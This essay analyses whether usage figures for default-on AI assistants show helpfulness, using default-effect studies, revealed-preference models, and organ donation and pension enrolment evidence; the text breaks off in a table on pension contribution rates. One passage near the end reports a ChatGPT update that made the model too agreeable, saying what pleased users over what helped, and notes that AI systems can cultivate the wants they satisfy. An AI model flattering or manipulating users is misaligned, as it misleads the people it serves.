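# What AI usage numbers say about helpfulness when the assistant is the default

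## What usage numbers count and what a default does

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text or carries out tasks when a person asks in ordinary language. Many people now have one without having looked for it, because it came with their phone, their search engine began putting AI-written answers above its links, or their employer bought it for the whole office. The companies that make these assistants publish figures for how many people use them. How strongly a big figure suggests that an assistant helps depends on what the company counts as use and what a person would have to do to avoid being counted.

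Suppose someone searches Google for a pharmacy's opening hours. Google shows an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that appears on many of its results pages, above the links. The person did not ask for it, scrolls past it and finds the hours on the pharmacy's own site. If the monthly count includes everyone whose results page carried a summary, this person counts as a user. The count also includes someone who trusted a wrong summary and drove to a closed shop, and someone who got the right answer a few seconds sooner.

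### What the metrics count

A usage metric is any count of people's contact with a product, whether slight or deliberate. The common metrics differ mainly in how much a person had to do to be counted.

| Metric | What puts a person in the count | What can raise it without anyone choosing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, impressions | The feature appeared on their screen | Showing it on more pages |
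| Opens, sessions | They opened the assistant, on purpose or by accident | A larger button, or one nearer the cursor |
| Messages, prompts | They typed or spoke a request | Connecting an existing search box to the assistant |
| Paid seats, subscribers | Somebody paid, perhaps an employer | Adding the assistant to a plan people already buy |
| Retention | They met the product again in a later week or month | Leaving the default in place |

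The most quoted figure, monthly active users, counts each person who used the product at least once in the month. Each company decides whether seeing, opening or prompting the product counts as use, so two companies' totals may not be comparable. Survey figures can be just as loose. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*, a trade-press report on American consumers, counted anyone who had used a tool at least once. Of 840 people who had used a dedicated AI platform, 83% had used OpenAI's ChatGPT and 48% had used Google's Gemini. Those percentages measure reach, so the 48% includes anyone who tried Gemini once and disliked it.

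Interface design can raise several of these counts. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) describes 90 screenshots, collected over four months from September 2024, of AI features added to 53 existing programs and apps. In Notion, an app for notes and databases, pressing the space bar could launch the assistant, while other commands needed a slash. WhatsApp's search bar, which people used to find contacts and old conversations, now also led to Meta's assistant. Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in both side toolbars, in the menu bar, in a tooltip and whenever the reader selected text. The collection leans towards software that the three researchers and their acquaintances use, so the paper gives no frequencies. The screenshots show that such designs exist in widely used products, but not how many extra opens or prompts they generate.

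Payment is often firmer evidence than usage, but it is harder to interpret when the assistant is sold as part of a bundle. In January 2025, Microsoft announced price rises of 30% for family and 43% for personal subscriptions to Microsoft 365, its office suite. Beignon and colleagues cite this as a case of a company using AI features to justify a higher price. A subscriber who stays is willing to pay the new price for Word, Excel, storage and the assistant together, but that doesn't show what they would pay for the assistant alone.

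None of these metrics measures benefit, meaning how much better off a person is with the assistant than with what they would otherwise have used. Someone who asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula might otherwise have found it in a help page within a minute, or might have waited two days for a colleague. The log shows one prompt in either case, though the benefit is much larger in the second. Benefit can also be negative, as it was for the driver outside the closed pharmacy. Measuring it directly requires comparing people who have the assistant with similar people who do not, which is why researchers have run experiments that hide AI Overviews from some searchers.

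We can still learn something from usage, and we can learn more when the use is more deliberate. Someone who opens a separate chatbot, pays for it with their own money and comes back every working day for a year has had many chances to notice if it is not worth the money. That record is better evidence than an impression on a results page. Defaults make usage harder to interpret because they can produce even repeated contact without those decisions.

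### Four arrangements that people call defaults

Strictly speaking, a default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. In discussions of AI products, the word covers at least four arrangements, which give users quite different amounts of choice.

A default is a preset option that the user can change. When Notion users created a new database, it already contained an "AI Summary" field. They could get rid of it, but less easily than other fields, because the menu offered "ignore" instead of "delete". Someone who leaves the field in place may like it or may not have bothered to remove it.

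Preinstallation and prominent placement work differently, since rival products remain available and nobody has to switch anything off. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones come with Gemini, and a long press on the power button starts it. The French search engine Qwant put a large box for AI-generated answers above its web results, so anyone who wanted the links had to scroll further. Qwant called the answer in the box a "flash" response, but Beignon and colleagues note that it arrived long after the links had loaded.

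Some AI features cannot be turned off. The sports-tracking app Strava introduced AI comments on people's workouts without a setting to disable them, and Snapchat kept its assistant at the top of the conversation list and did not let users remove it. These features are barely defaults, because users get them whether or not they act. Users can avoid them only by leaving the app, which means giving up their training history or their friends there. The number of people who received AI comments on their runs is therefore close to the number who record runs on Strava.

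Finally, an employer can buy licences. If a firm pays for a thousand employees to have Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, the thousand seats reflect what the firm's managers expected of it. An employee may never open it, rely on it all day, or open it now and then to be seen using it. The number of seats is the same in each case, and distinguishing these cases would require records of what employees did with the assistant.

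### How a default works on people

The default effect is the change in how many people end up with an option because it is the default. Psychologists and economists have proposed several causes, and the cause determines whether usage is partial evidence of benefit or no evidence at all.

The plainest reason people stay with a default is effort. Leaving can take time, money or paperwork, and the person also has to work out what they would rather have. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement. If a person has weighed the matter and stays because leaving is too much trouble, we can infer that they would gain too little by leaving to justify the trouble. When leaving takes only one click, that puts a fairly tight limit on how badly the default can be serving them.

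That reasoning fails when people stay through inattention, meaning that they never consider leaving. The 2012 paper *Default pull* rightly lists inattention separately from switching costs, because an inattentive person stays no matter how much they would gain by leaving. The usage count includes them whether the assistant helps them or wastes their time, so their presence in it is no evidence either way.

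People may also take a default as advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Participants playing policymakers tended to choose the default that matched their own preferences, and participants who saw a policymaker's default inferred what that policymaker thought people should do. Following a default for this reason can be sensible, as when a new employee who knows nothing about pensions assumes that the firm picked a decent plan. But such usage reflects the user's trust in whoever set the default, and it is evidence of benefit only to the extent that they know what is good for the user and act on it. A company that needs high adoption figures to justify an investment is a less reliable guide than a company with no stake in those figures.

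The default may also become the reference point from which people judge the alternatives. Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Partitioning Default Effects* with an imagined home renovation. A contractor has fitted 18 light bulbs, either inefficient incandescent ones at $9 for the set or efficient fluorescent ones at $54, and offers to swap them for the other type with no labour charge. In the first experiment, with 190 participants, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were. A second experiment with 126 people found nearly the same gap. Participants also wrote down their thoughts about the choice. They tended to think of the installed bulb's advantages earlier and to list more of them, and these differences predicted what they chose. Their choices were not predicted by the time they took or by their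 ratings of how far they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes.

In a third experiment, the researchers controlled which bulb participants thought about first. When participants first had to list points in favour of the installed bulb, the default made a difference of 39 percentage points. When they first had to list points in favour of the other bulb, the difference fell to 7 points and was not statistically significant. Dinner and colleagues conclude that reversing the order eliminates the default effect. It may be safer to say that the reversed order offset the effect, since the two worked in opposite directions and the default still moved choices by roughly 16 to 23 points when averaged over both orders. The experiment also involved an imaginary purchase of only one kind of product, and the researchers themselves expect effort and implied advice to matter more in other settings.

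If reference points do matter for AI assistants, a user who stays with the default does so because they prefer it, not out of laziness or inattention, and would say so if asked. But they might have preferred the alternative just as sincerely if it had come first, so their use reveals a real preference that the default helped to create.

A default also exposes a product to people who would never have tried it. If some of them learn what an assistant does well and keep using it, their continued use is decent evidence that it helps them. Of all the ways a default can raise usage, this is the one where usage figures best reflect helpfulness. Exposure doesn't guarantee continued use, though. PYMNTS observes that Apple's Siri comes with every iPhone but has not become a main way into conversational AI, and suggests that placement is not enough when a product falls short of what people expect. That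 is a reason to take sustained use seriously. But people learn only about the default this way, not about its rivals. Someone who has only ever used the assistant on their phone may know that it is better than having none, but not whether another would suit them better.

The mix of these causes will depend on the setting, and may depend on how quickly people decide. *The Limits of Defaults*, which reports four experiments and a small meta-analysis, found that defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. The light-bulb experiment found no such link with decision time, so the question is not settled. If quick decisions do favour defaults, the effect should appear with summaries on search pages, which people deal with in seconds.

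### How large default effects are

The main estimate of a default's effect comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019). This meta-analysis pooled 58 comparisons from earlier studies, covering 73,675 people, between opt-out arrangements, where a person must act to leave, and opt-in ones, where a person must act to join. On average, opt-out raised uptake by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. In the 38 comparisons where people made a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

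Effects varied widely around this average. The default significantly increased uptake in 46 comparisons, had no significant effect in 10, and significantly reduced uptake in 2. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and for designs that independent raters judged to imply a recommendation or make the default feel like the status quo. How easy it was to leave the default made no detectable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues caution that this hardly varied across the experiments, whereas it varies a lot across real products.

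Researchers have since disagreed about the wider evidence on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave the options and financial incentives more or less alone. Defaults are one type. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43, with 0.62 for defaults. These averages may be too high if journals and researchers favour positive results, a problem known as publication bias. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data to correct for this and found an overall average of 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the corrected average was 0.12, and the evidence was almost evenly balanced between some effect and none. When the analysis used only the most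 precise estimate from each study, that figure rose to 0.23, with odds of about three to one in favour of an effect.

Trials outside the journals show the same pattern for nudges in general. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) examined every trial run by two American government "nudge units" and found that the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in a sample of published papers. They excluded default changes, which they say tend to have larger effects. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) report corrected averages close to zero for nudges, but also name defaults as an exception.

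That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both exceptions cite the 2019 meta-analysis and add no new data. The meta-analysis's checks for publication bias were reassuring (if anything, they suggested that large effects were missing from the literature), but such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, from 2023, gives a separate average of 0.58 for defaults, but this is based on only 14 effects and has an interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

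Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes these corrections, arguing that the near-zero averages depend on assuming that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Since 91% of the observed estimates are positive, this assumption implies many unpublished negative results to fill in the other half of the curve. A skewed distribution, with many tiny positive effects and a few big ones, would fit the same data without those unpublished results. The post estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive results, but an average that excludes negative results is likely to be above zero.

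It seems that defaults often change what people end up with, sometimes by a lot, and that 27 points is a poor forecast for any particular product. It is an even worse forecast for AI assistants, because the literature search behind the 2019 figure ended in May 2017, years before the present assistants existed. The experiments it collected also compared opting in with opting out, a choice that Strava users and employees with a company licence never had.

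## Theory: what can be inferred from use under a default

The best argument for treating usage as evidence of helpfulness is revealed preference, the economists' term for inferring what people prefer from their observed choices. Even when an assistant is the default, typing a request and reading the answer take time and effort, and anyone who finds the product not worth it can stop. Users also know things that an outside evaluator doesn't, such as how urgent the question was and how long the alternative would have taken. If millions of people keep making this small effort, the simplest explanation is that they get something in return.

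OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats people returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The post puts less weight on time spent, because a person who got what they came for may leave sooner.

Survey evidence supports the same conclusion. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Frequency of use predicted the answers better than anything else the researchers measured. Regular users' median valuation was $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users, with other characteristics held constant, while access to a paid subscription was associated with only $2.90 more. However, respondents reported both their usage and their valuation, so people who consider themselves keen on AI may have given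 high answers to both.

Behaviour can also reveal preferences that people fail to put into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people chose between pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions describing their preferences. On average, an AI agent given the choices predicted what people would pick more accurately than an agent given the instructions. The test somewhat favoured choices, because it scored the agents on predicting choices and not on leaving anyone better off. Participants also had to pick one lottery or the other, whereas a default lets people skip choosing.

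The argument's weak point is the claim that people stop using a product when it no longer serves them. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment card records to study months when a customer's card was replaced, so that keeping a subscription required an active renewal. Across ten subscription services, cancellations were much more common in those months. Einav and colleagues estimate that inertia roughly doubles what sellers earn from a given group of subscribers, on average. Some people who lapsed may have wanted the service but not got round to renewing, which would also be inertia. But if people keep paying for things they no longer want, they are unlikely to be quicker to switch off a free feature.

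### A small model

Suppose an assistant is either on or off for each person. Let *v* be its benefit to them, which is negative for someone who would rather be without it. Let *c* be the effort of changing the setting, measured in the same units. Let *a* be the share of people who are attentive, meaning that they consider changing the setting. Everyone else keeps the default. Assume for now that whether someone is attentive is independent of *v*.

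With the default on, the only people who leave are attentive ones who would lose more than *c* by staying:

Share using it, default on = 1 − *a* × (share with *v* below −*c*)

With the default off, the only people who join are attentive ones who would gain more than *c*:

Share using it, default off = *a* × (share with *v* above *c*)

Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 want the assistant, 50 would rather be without it, and 20 care too little to change the setting in either direction. Let *a* be 0.6.

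| Group | People | Using it, default on | Using it, default off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want it | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Would rather be without it | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Hardly care | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 18 |

Usage is 70% in one case and 18% in the other, although the people and the assistant are the same. When the assistant is on by default, 20 people are left with it who would rather not have it, and when it is off by default, 12 people who want it go without.

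Someone who reads the company's announcement sees only the 70%. They can work out that 30% of people left, so the attentive share *a* times the unwilling share must equal 0.3, but they can't determine either share. If everyone is attentive, 30% of people are unwilling. If *a* is 0.6, 50% are unwilling, and if *a* is 0.4, 75% are. If *a* is 0.3, everyone would rather be without the assistant, and its users are the people who never thought about the setting.

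Higher usage under a default doesn't fix this, since 95% usage is compatible with anything from 5% to 100% of people being unwilling. In this model, 18% usage under an opt-in arrangement is better evidence of benefit, because it means that at least 18% of people expect to gain more than *c*, whatever the value of *a*.

Outside evidence about attention would narrow the range. If *a* were known to be between 0.5 and 0.8, for instance, 70% usage would mean that the unwilling share is between 37.5% and 60%. Researchers have estimated inattention among search users and the cost of opting out in pensions, but either number could be quite different for an AI assistant.

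Usage also depends on how hard it is to turn the assistant off, which the company often controls. Suppose a redesign makes the off switch harder to find, so that half of the 50 unwilling people no longer think turning the assistant off is worth the trouble. Usage rises from 70% to 85%, although the assistant is no more helpful.

### What two defaults reveal

Researchers can learn much more if they observe usage under both defaults. In *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) show how to recover the preferences of consistent choosers, the people who end up with the same option whichever is the default. Their method works even if each person has faced only one default and nobody can tell which individuals are consistent.

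It relies on the people who went against their default. In the example, 18% turned the assistant on when it came switched off, and 30% turned it off when it came switched on. If the default pulls everyone in the same direction, only consistent choosers would do either of these things. Together they make up 48% of the population, and the share of them who prefer the assistant is:

18 / (18 + 30) = 37.5%

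This matches the share among the 80 people with a clear preference, 30 / (30 + 50), because willing and unwilling people are equally attentive in the model.

The result depends on four assumptions. The default must affect only what people do, not what they prefer. The default people face must be unrelated to what they would choose, as when a company assigns it at random. Comparing last year's opt-in users with this year's opt-out users would violate this assumption if the assistant improved in between. People who choose the same option under both defaults must prefer it. And nobody may always reject whichever option is the default.

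If an AI assistant's default becomes people's reference point, as in the light-bulb experiment, there may be no settled preference for the method to recover. Goldin and Reck treat reference points as another framing effect to remove, which assumes that such a preference exists. People who choose the same option under either default can also be mistaken. Someone who believes an assistant's invented citations will want it under either default, and the formula counts that choice as a preference. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their approach corrects only for the observed framing effect, not for other biases.

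Contrarians are a smaller problem. Some people may choose against any default, turning the assistant off if it starts on and on if it starts off. They would add equally to the 18 and the 30, which would pull the estimate towards one half. Since 37.5% is below half, the true figure for consistent choosers could only be lower.

Goldin and Reck applied the formula to a large American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Participation was 49.1% when employees had to sign up and 85.9% when they were enrolled automatically. Consistent choosers therefore made up 63.2% of employees (the 49.1% who signed up themselves plus the 14.1% who opted out), and 77.7% of them preferred to enrol.

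The formula gives no information about the other 52 people in the assistant example, of whom 40 are inattentive and 12 are attentive but hardly care. They keep the default setting, on or off, and would do so whether the assistant was wonderful or useless for them. Without further assumptions, we know only that the share of the whole population who prefer the assistant lies between the two usage figures, 18% and 70%. If there may be contrarians, the range widens to between 0% and 88%.

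The pension data suggest that the other 52 do not want the same things as the 48. Groups of employees who chose more consistently also leaned more towards enrolment. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimate that 70.9% of the inconsistent employees preferred to enrol. The estimate is 56.1% under a model in which people resist the default only when enough is at stake.

With an assistant, the gap could be wide enough to reverse the majority, because people who want a tool may look for it while people whom it mildly annoys put up with it. Suppose 30 people want the assistant and 50 don't, and that 90% of the first group and 40% of the second are attentive. Then 27 people turn the assistant on when it is off by default, and 20 turn it off when it is on by default, so the formula gives 57%. That is the correct share among consistent choosers, but only 37.5% of everyone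 with a clear preference wants the assistant.

One remedy is to get more people to choose. Goldin and Reck suggest varying something that affects how easily the default sways people but not what they want, such as how much paperwork it takes to opt out. In their invented example about privacy settings, 53% of people who choose consistently from the start prefer to let a company use their data, compared with 25% of people who become consistent only when conditions for choosing improve. A software company could run a similar test by reminding a random half of its users that they can turn the assistant off.

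Even a full count of preferences would omit how much people gain or lose. Suppose that each of the 30 willing people would gain $40 a month from having the assistant on, and each of the 50 unwilling people would lose $2. Ignoring switching costs and the 20 who hardly care, default-on produces a net gain of $1,160 a month, compared with $720 for default-off. Default-on would then be the better policy, even though most people with a clear preference would rather be without the assistant. If the willing would instead gain $2 each and the unwilling would lose $40, default-on produces a net loss of $740, although usage is still 70%.

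### When one person's choices conflict

Goldin and Reck assume that a true preference underlies people's choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid this assumption. They use choices to guide judgements about welfare because they are the person's choices, not because they reveal an underlying preference.

Bernheim and Rangel call a feature of a situation an "ancillary condition" if it may affect what someone chooses but an evaluator does not treat it as relevant to the chooser's welfare. One of their examples is the prominence of a default. They define one option as unambiguously better than a second if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions. They prove that, among criteria that never overrule a person's choice, this one ranks the most options.

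The ranking is clear for the 48 consistent choosers. The other 52 have the assistant under one default and not under the other, so neither outcome counts as better for them. This answer is defensible, but it leaves the question open for the people who account for the gap between 18% and 70%.

Bernheim and Rangel narrow the ambiguity by setting aside choices that people made without properly taking in their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step into traffic coming from the right. Nobody would infer that these pedestrians wanted an accident. For an assistant, a researcher could ask users whether they know they can turn it off, and disregard the choices of those who don't. But an inattentive person's behaviour under the opposite default is just as suspect. Setting both aside leaves no evidence of what that person prefers, so the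 researcher needs a new choice, such as one from an active-choice screen that makes people pick before continuing.

They are also wary of favoring the more common choice, since people may choose best in a rare situation. So if a billion people leave a feature on without thinking about it and a few thousand have to decide, the few thousand may be the better guide.

### What stays informative

Changes in opt-outs can show whether an assistant is getting better or worse for people, even when the level of usage can't show whether it helps them. Suppose 30% of people who joined in January turned it off, compared with 36% of those who joined in June. If attention and switching costs were the same for both groups, the unwilling share grew by a fifth, whatever the value of *a*. With *a* at 0.6, that share rose from 50% to 60%. But if *a* rose from 0.6 to 0.72, perhaps because a newspaper explained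 where to find the setting, the unwilling share didn't change.

People may pay more attention to a default when it gets worse. In *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, a study of American prescription-drug insurance, Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2021) found that both inattention and switching costs kept people in their existing plans. In claims from 2007 to 2010, people were also more likely to reconsider when their plan got worse, for example because the premium rose. If users of assistants behave similarly, opt-outs will exaggerate a decline in quality but still rise when quality falls. A redesign that hides the off switch is more misleading, because it reduces opt-outs without improving the assistant.

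Repeated, effortful use is still stronger evidence, since a user who merely accepts the default sends no prompts. How strong it is depends on whether users can tell a good answer from a bad one. A programmer quickly finds out if code doesn't run, but someone who asks about a rash may never learn that the answer was wrong. People may also return for answers that please them. OpenAI admits that a 2025 update made ChatGPT too agreeable, so it sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what helped. Research on engagement finds similar gaps between what people do and what they prefer on reflection. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds that AI systems can encourage the wants they then satisfy, which would make even persistent use weaker evidence of benefit.

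### Visible summaries and chat windows

The model fits an AI summary that appears on every results page quite well. The summary is either there or not, and people see it without doing anything. If a search engine offers no way to turn summaries off, *c* becomes the inconvenience of switching to another search engine. Suppose only 2 of the 50 unwilling people dislike the summaries enough to switch. With *a* at 0.6, usage is 98.8%, and nearly all the dissatisfaction is missing from the figures.

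Models of defaults that people must opt out of fit a chat window poorly, because ignoring an icon takes almost no effort and few people have a reason to remove it. The more relevant measure is how many prompts they send. Inattention keeps use high when people must opt out, but it lowers the prompt count, since someone who never thinks of the chat window sends nothing. A low count may therefore understate how many people the assistant could help.

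Modeling each prompt separately makes more sense. A person sends a prompt when they expect the answer to be worth more than the effort of asking, and a default reduces that effort. Suppose that reaching the assistant used to take 20 seconds and a new button cuts this to 5. People value the extra prompts at between 5 and 20 seconds of effort, because they would already have sent any prompt worth more. Each extra prompt therefore brings a net gain of at most 15 seconds, while each prompt they would have sent anyway now saves them the full 15. The number of prompts could double with only a modest increase in benefit, even if every user were attentive and judged the answers correctly.

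The link that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found between frequency and value applies mainly to this second kind of product. They named tools such as ChatGPT and Claude in their question, and they note that respondents may not have fully considered AI built into search results. Some products fall in between, such as WhatsApp's search bar, where a person looking for an old conversation could send Meta's assistant a prompt by accident.

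## Organ donation and retirement savings: enrolment and outcome

Governments and employers changed defaults long before software companies did, and researchers have followed some of the results for decades. Organ donation and retirement saving are the best-documented cases. In both, we can compare the number of people a default enrols with the intended result, which is transplants for organ donation and money in old age for retirement saving. AI assistants are too new to have a record like this.

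### Counting donors

Some countries have an opt-in rule for organ donation and others have an opt-out rule. In *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, Johnson and Goldstein (2004) describe an online experiment, first published in 2003, on how much the rule affects people's choices. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state. One group read that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and another that residents were donors unless they declined. A third group had to choose, with no default. Anyone could change their status with a click. In the opt-in group, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% in the opt-out group and 79% of those who had to choose.

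This is good evidence for the opt-out default, which gave nearly the same result as asking people directly. The opt-in default missed almost half of those who would have said yes. Goldin and Reck's formula for consistent choosers also supports the opt-out default. Since 42% went against the opt-in default and 18% against the opt-out one, 70% of consistent choosers wanted to donate. With only about 54 people in each group, the difference between this 70% and the 79% who said yes when asked directly could easily be chance.

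Johnson and Goldstein also compared real consent rates in 11 European countries. In the four opt-in countries, rates ranged from 4% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands. The Dutch government had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but they didn't raise the rate. Among the seven opt-out countries, Sweden had a rate of 86% and the rest had 98% or more. The rate was 12% in Germany, which was opt-in, and 99.98% in neighbouring Austria, which was opt-out.

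The German figure, however, counts people who signed up, while the Austrian figure counts people who did not object, including any who had never heard of the law. The Austrian figure resembles a monthly user total that includes everyone whose search results carried an AI summary.

Consent rates differed by a factor of more than six between opt-out and opt-in countries, but actual donation rates differed much less. Johnson and Goldstein analysed donations from people who died between 1991 and 2001, controlling for religion, education and transplant facilities. Opt-out countries had 16.4 donors per million inhabitants and opt-in countries had 14.1, a difference of 16%.

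### From registration to transplant

Most people who register as organ donors never donate, because organs can usually be used only if the person dies in hospital after the brain has stopped working. Staff then have to recognise the patient as a possible donor and talk to the family. If the family agrees, the hospital needs surgeons to remove the organs and a recipient who is a good match.

The family's decision weakens the default most directly. In their review *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) note that relatives nearly always have the final say, officially or unofficially. In Austria, however, doctors can remove organs without consulting the family unless the person opted out.

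Suppose 100 people die in circumstances that would allow donation. Under an opt-in law, 15 of them had registered as donors, and under an opt-out law, 98 had not objected. If doctors ask all 100 families and 60 agree, there are 60 donors under either law. The default changes the number of donors only if it changes what families say or whether doctors ask them.

Families may have good reason to give a default registration little weight. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people saw a presumed wish to donate as weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one. It also cites an analysis of how consent rules work in different countries, which concluded that switching to opt-out would increase organ recovery by at most 5% where doctors respect families' wishes. According to Steffel and colleagues, family refusals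 rose in Chile after the country adopted opt-out, but not in Wales.

Hospital practice can matter more than the register. In one study in the same review, 81.6% of families agreed to cornea donation when staff asked in person, and 55.2% when staff asked by telephone. Spain, which has the world's highest donation rate, adopted opt-out in 1979, but donations began to rise only about ten years later. Dallacker and colleagues report that experts attribute the rise to changes such as a national network of transplant coordinators and staff training.

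### Countries that changed the default

The most direct test is to compare donations before and after a country switches to an opt-out system. Dallacker and colleagues studied Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, the only five of 39 opt-out countries that met their requirements for data and for a real change in practice. They modelled deceased donors in each country as a steady trend, with a possible jump when the law changed and a drop during the COVID-19 pandemic.

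The odds of donation were already growing by about 2.7% a year before the switch to opt-out. The best estimate is that the switch lowered the odds by 1.7%, with an interval from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. That interval excludes a gain near 16%, but it may be too narrow because the model makes little allowance for good and bad years that affect a whole country. Growth did not speed up after the switch either. The researchers had no comparison group of countries that kept opt-in, so they had to assume that the earlier trends would have continued.

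In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) studied 24 countries that began with opt-in, six of which switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023. For each of the six, they estimated how donor numbers changed relative to a comparison group, the countries that kept opt-in. They counted both deceased donors and living donors, who give a kidney or part of their liver.

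| Country | Switched | Deceased donors per million | Living donors per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina | 2005 | +5.22 | −4.90 |
| Wales | 2015 | +4.92 | −3.64 |
| England | 2020 | −3.25 | −7.41 |
| Netherlands | 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20 |
| Scotland | 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55 |
| Average | | +1.21 | −4.59 |

The average 7% rise in deceased donors is not statistically significant, but the average 29% fall in living donors is. The total supply of kidneys probably fell. A deceased donor provides about 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys on average, so 1.21 more deceased donors per million people would supply about two extra kidneys, while the fall in living donors could remove more than four. Kidneys from living donors also tend to last longer. However, deceased donors can provide hearts, which living donors cannot.

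The pandemic complicates these averages. England, the Netherlands and Scotland all switched in 2020 or 2021, when hospitals were postponing operations, and the comparison is valid only if the pandemic disrupted donation about as much in the countries that kept opt-in. The other three countries average about 3.2 more deceased donors and 4.1 fewer living donors, though none of their individual falls in living donors is statistically significant. Güntürkün and colleagues found results in the same direction when they excluded 2020 to 2023, but this removes every year after the switch for England, the Netherlands and Scotland, so the check uses only the other three countries to measure the effect of switching.

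Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that opt-out laws for deceased donation put off living donors because people think opt-out has solved the shortage. They tested this by asking 1,721 Germans and Austrians to imagine a country with opt-in or opt-out, where either 15% or 85% of people were registered. When 85% were registered, participants who imagined opt-out were less willing than those who imagined opt-in to donate to friends, acquaintances, distant relatives or strangers, by roughly a quarter to a third of a point on a seven-point scale. When 15% were registered, the law made no significant difference. Neither the law nor the registration rate affected willingness to donate to close family.

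This explanation probably covers only part of the 29% fall. Güntürkün and colleagues report that altruistic donations made up 10% of living kidney donations in Britain and 7% in the United States. Even if all these donors had withdrawn, the fall would have been about a third of that estimate, unless the figures leave out many donations to friends. In another of their experiments, Swiss participants who read that opt-out would not end the shortage became less confident about the supply of organs, but their average willingness to donate hardly changed.

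### Why other studies favour opt-out

The review by Steffel and colleagues reports much more positive results. Across 14 comparisons between countries, donation rates averaged about 30% higher under opt-out, although three of the comparisons showed no clear difference. Most studies of countries before and after a switch to opt-out also found increases. Kidney donations roughly doubled in Belgium after 1986, for example, but donations in Chile fell by 29% over two years.

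One of the most careful comparisons between countries comes from Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson (2014), in *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates*. They compared 25 opt-out and 23 opt-in countries from 2000 to 2012:

| Yearly number per million people | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Deceased donors | 14.24 | 9.98 |
| Living donors | 5.49 | 9.36 |
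| Kidney transplants, from both kinds of donor | 28.32 | 22.43 |

Opt-out countries had fewer living donors in this study too, but more kidney transplants overall. The researchers controlled for national income, road deaths, hospital beds, religion and legal tradition, and the result held when they left out Spain.

These studies disagree largely because they compare different things. Opt-out countries differ from opt-in countries in many ways besides the law, and Shepherd and colleagues did not control for health spending or transplant capacity. They also excluded every country that changed its law during those years. The older before-and-after studies mostly compare a country with its own past without allowing for trends, so the gains they attribute to the law may have come from better surgery or hospital organisation.

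The newer studies of switches could also be missing a delayed effect. Shepherd and colleagues argue that an opt-out law may contribute to changes that increase donations years later, as might have happened in Spain. A comparison between long-established systems could pick up that increase, but a study with only a few years of follow-up would miss it. The six countries studied by Güntürkün and colleagues all began with a "soft" version of opt-out, in which relatives can refuse, so the results may not apply to a strict system like Austria's.

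The studies of countries that switched defaults are more relevant for judging what the change does by itself. They suggest that the average effect on deceased donation is small and varies by country. The size of the fall in living donation is less certain, but the fall appears both in the countries that switched and in the comparison of long-established systems.

### Automatic enrolment in pensions

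Pensions are a closer parallel to AI assistants in one respect, because the person enrolled is also the one who is supposed to benefit. Many employees in the United States have a 401(k), a workplace retirement account with tax advantages. They pay in part of their salary, and the employer often makes a matching payment. Employees have to sign up for an opt-in plan, whereas with automatic enrolment the employer pays a preset share of their salary into a preset fund unless they choose otherwise.

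Madrian and Shea studied this change at a large American company in 2001. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. Among employees who had been there for 3 to 15 months, participation was 37% under opt-in and 86% under automatic enrolment. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees were still paying the default rate into the default fund.

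It would be a mistake to conclude that the default rate suited them. Another employer raised its default from 3% of pay to 6%, and Beshears and colleagues compare employees hired under each default after 15 to 24 months:

| Chosen rate | Default of 3% | Default of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Paying 3% | 28% of employees | 4% of employees |
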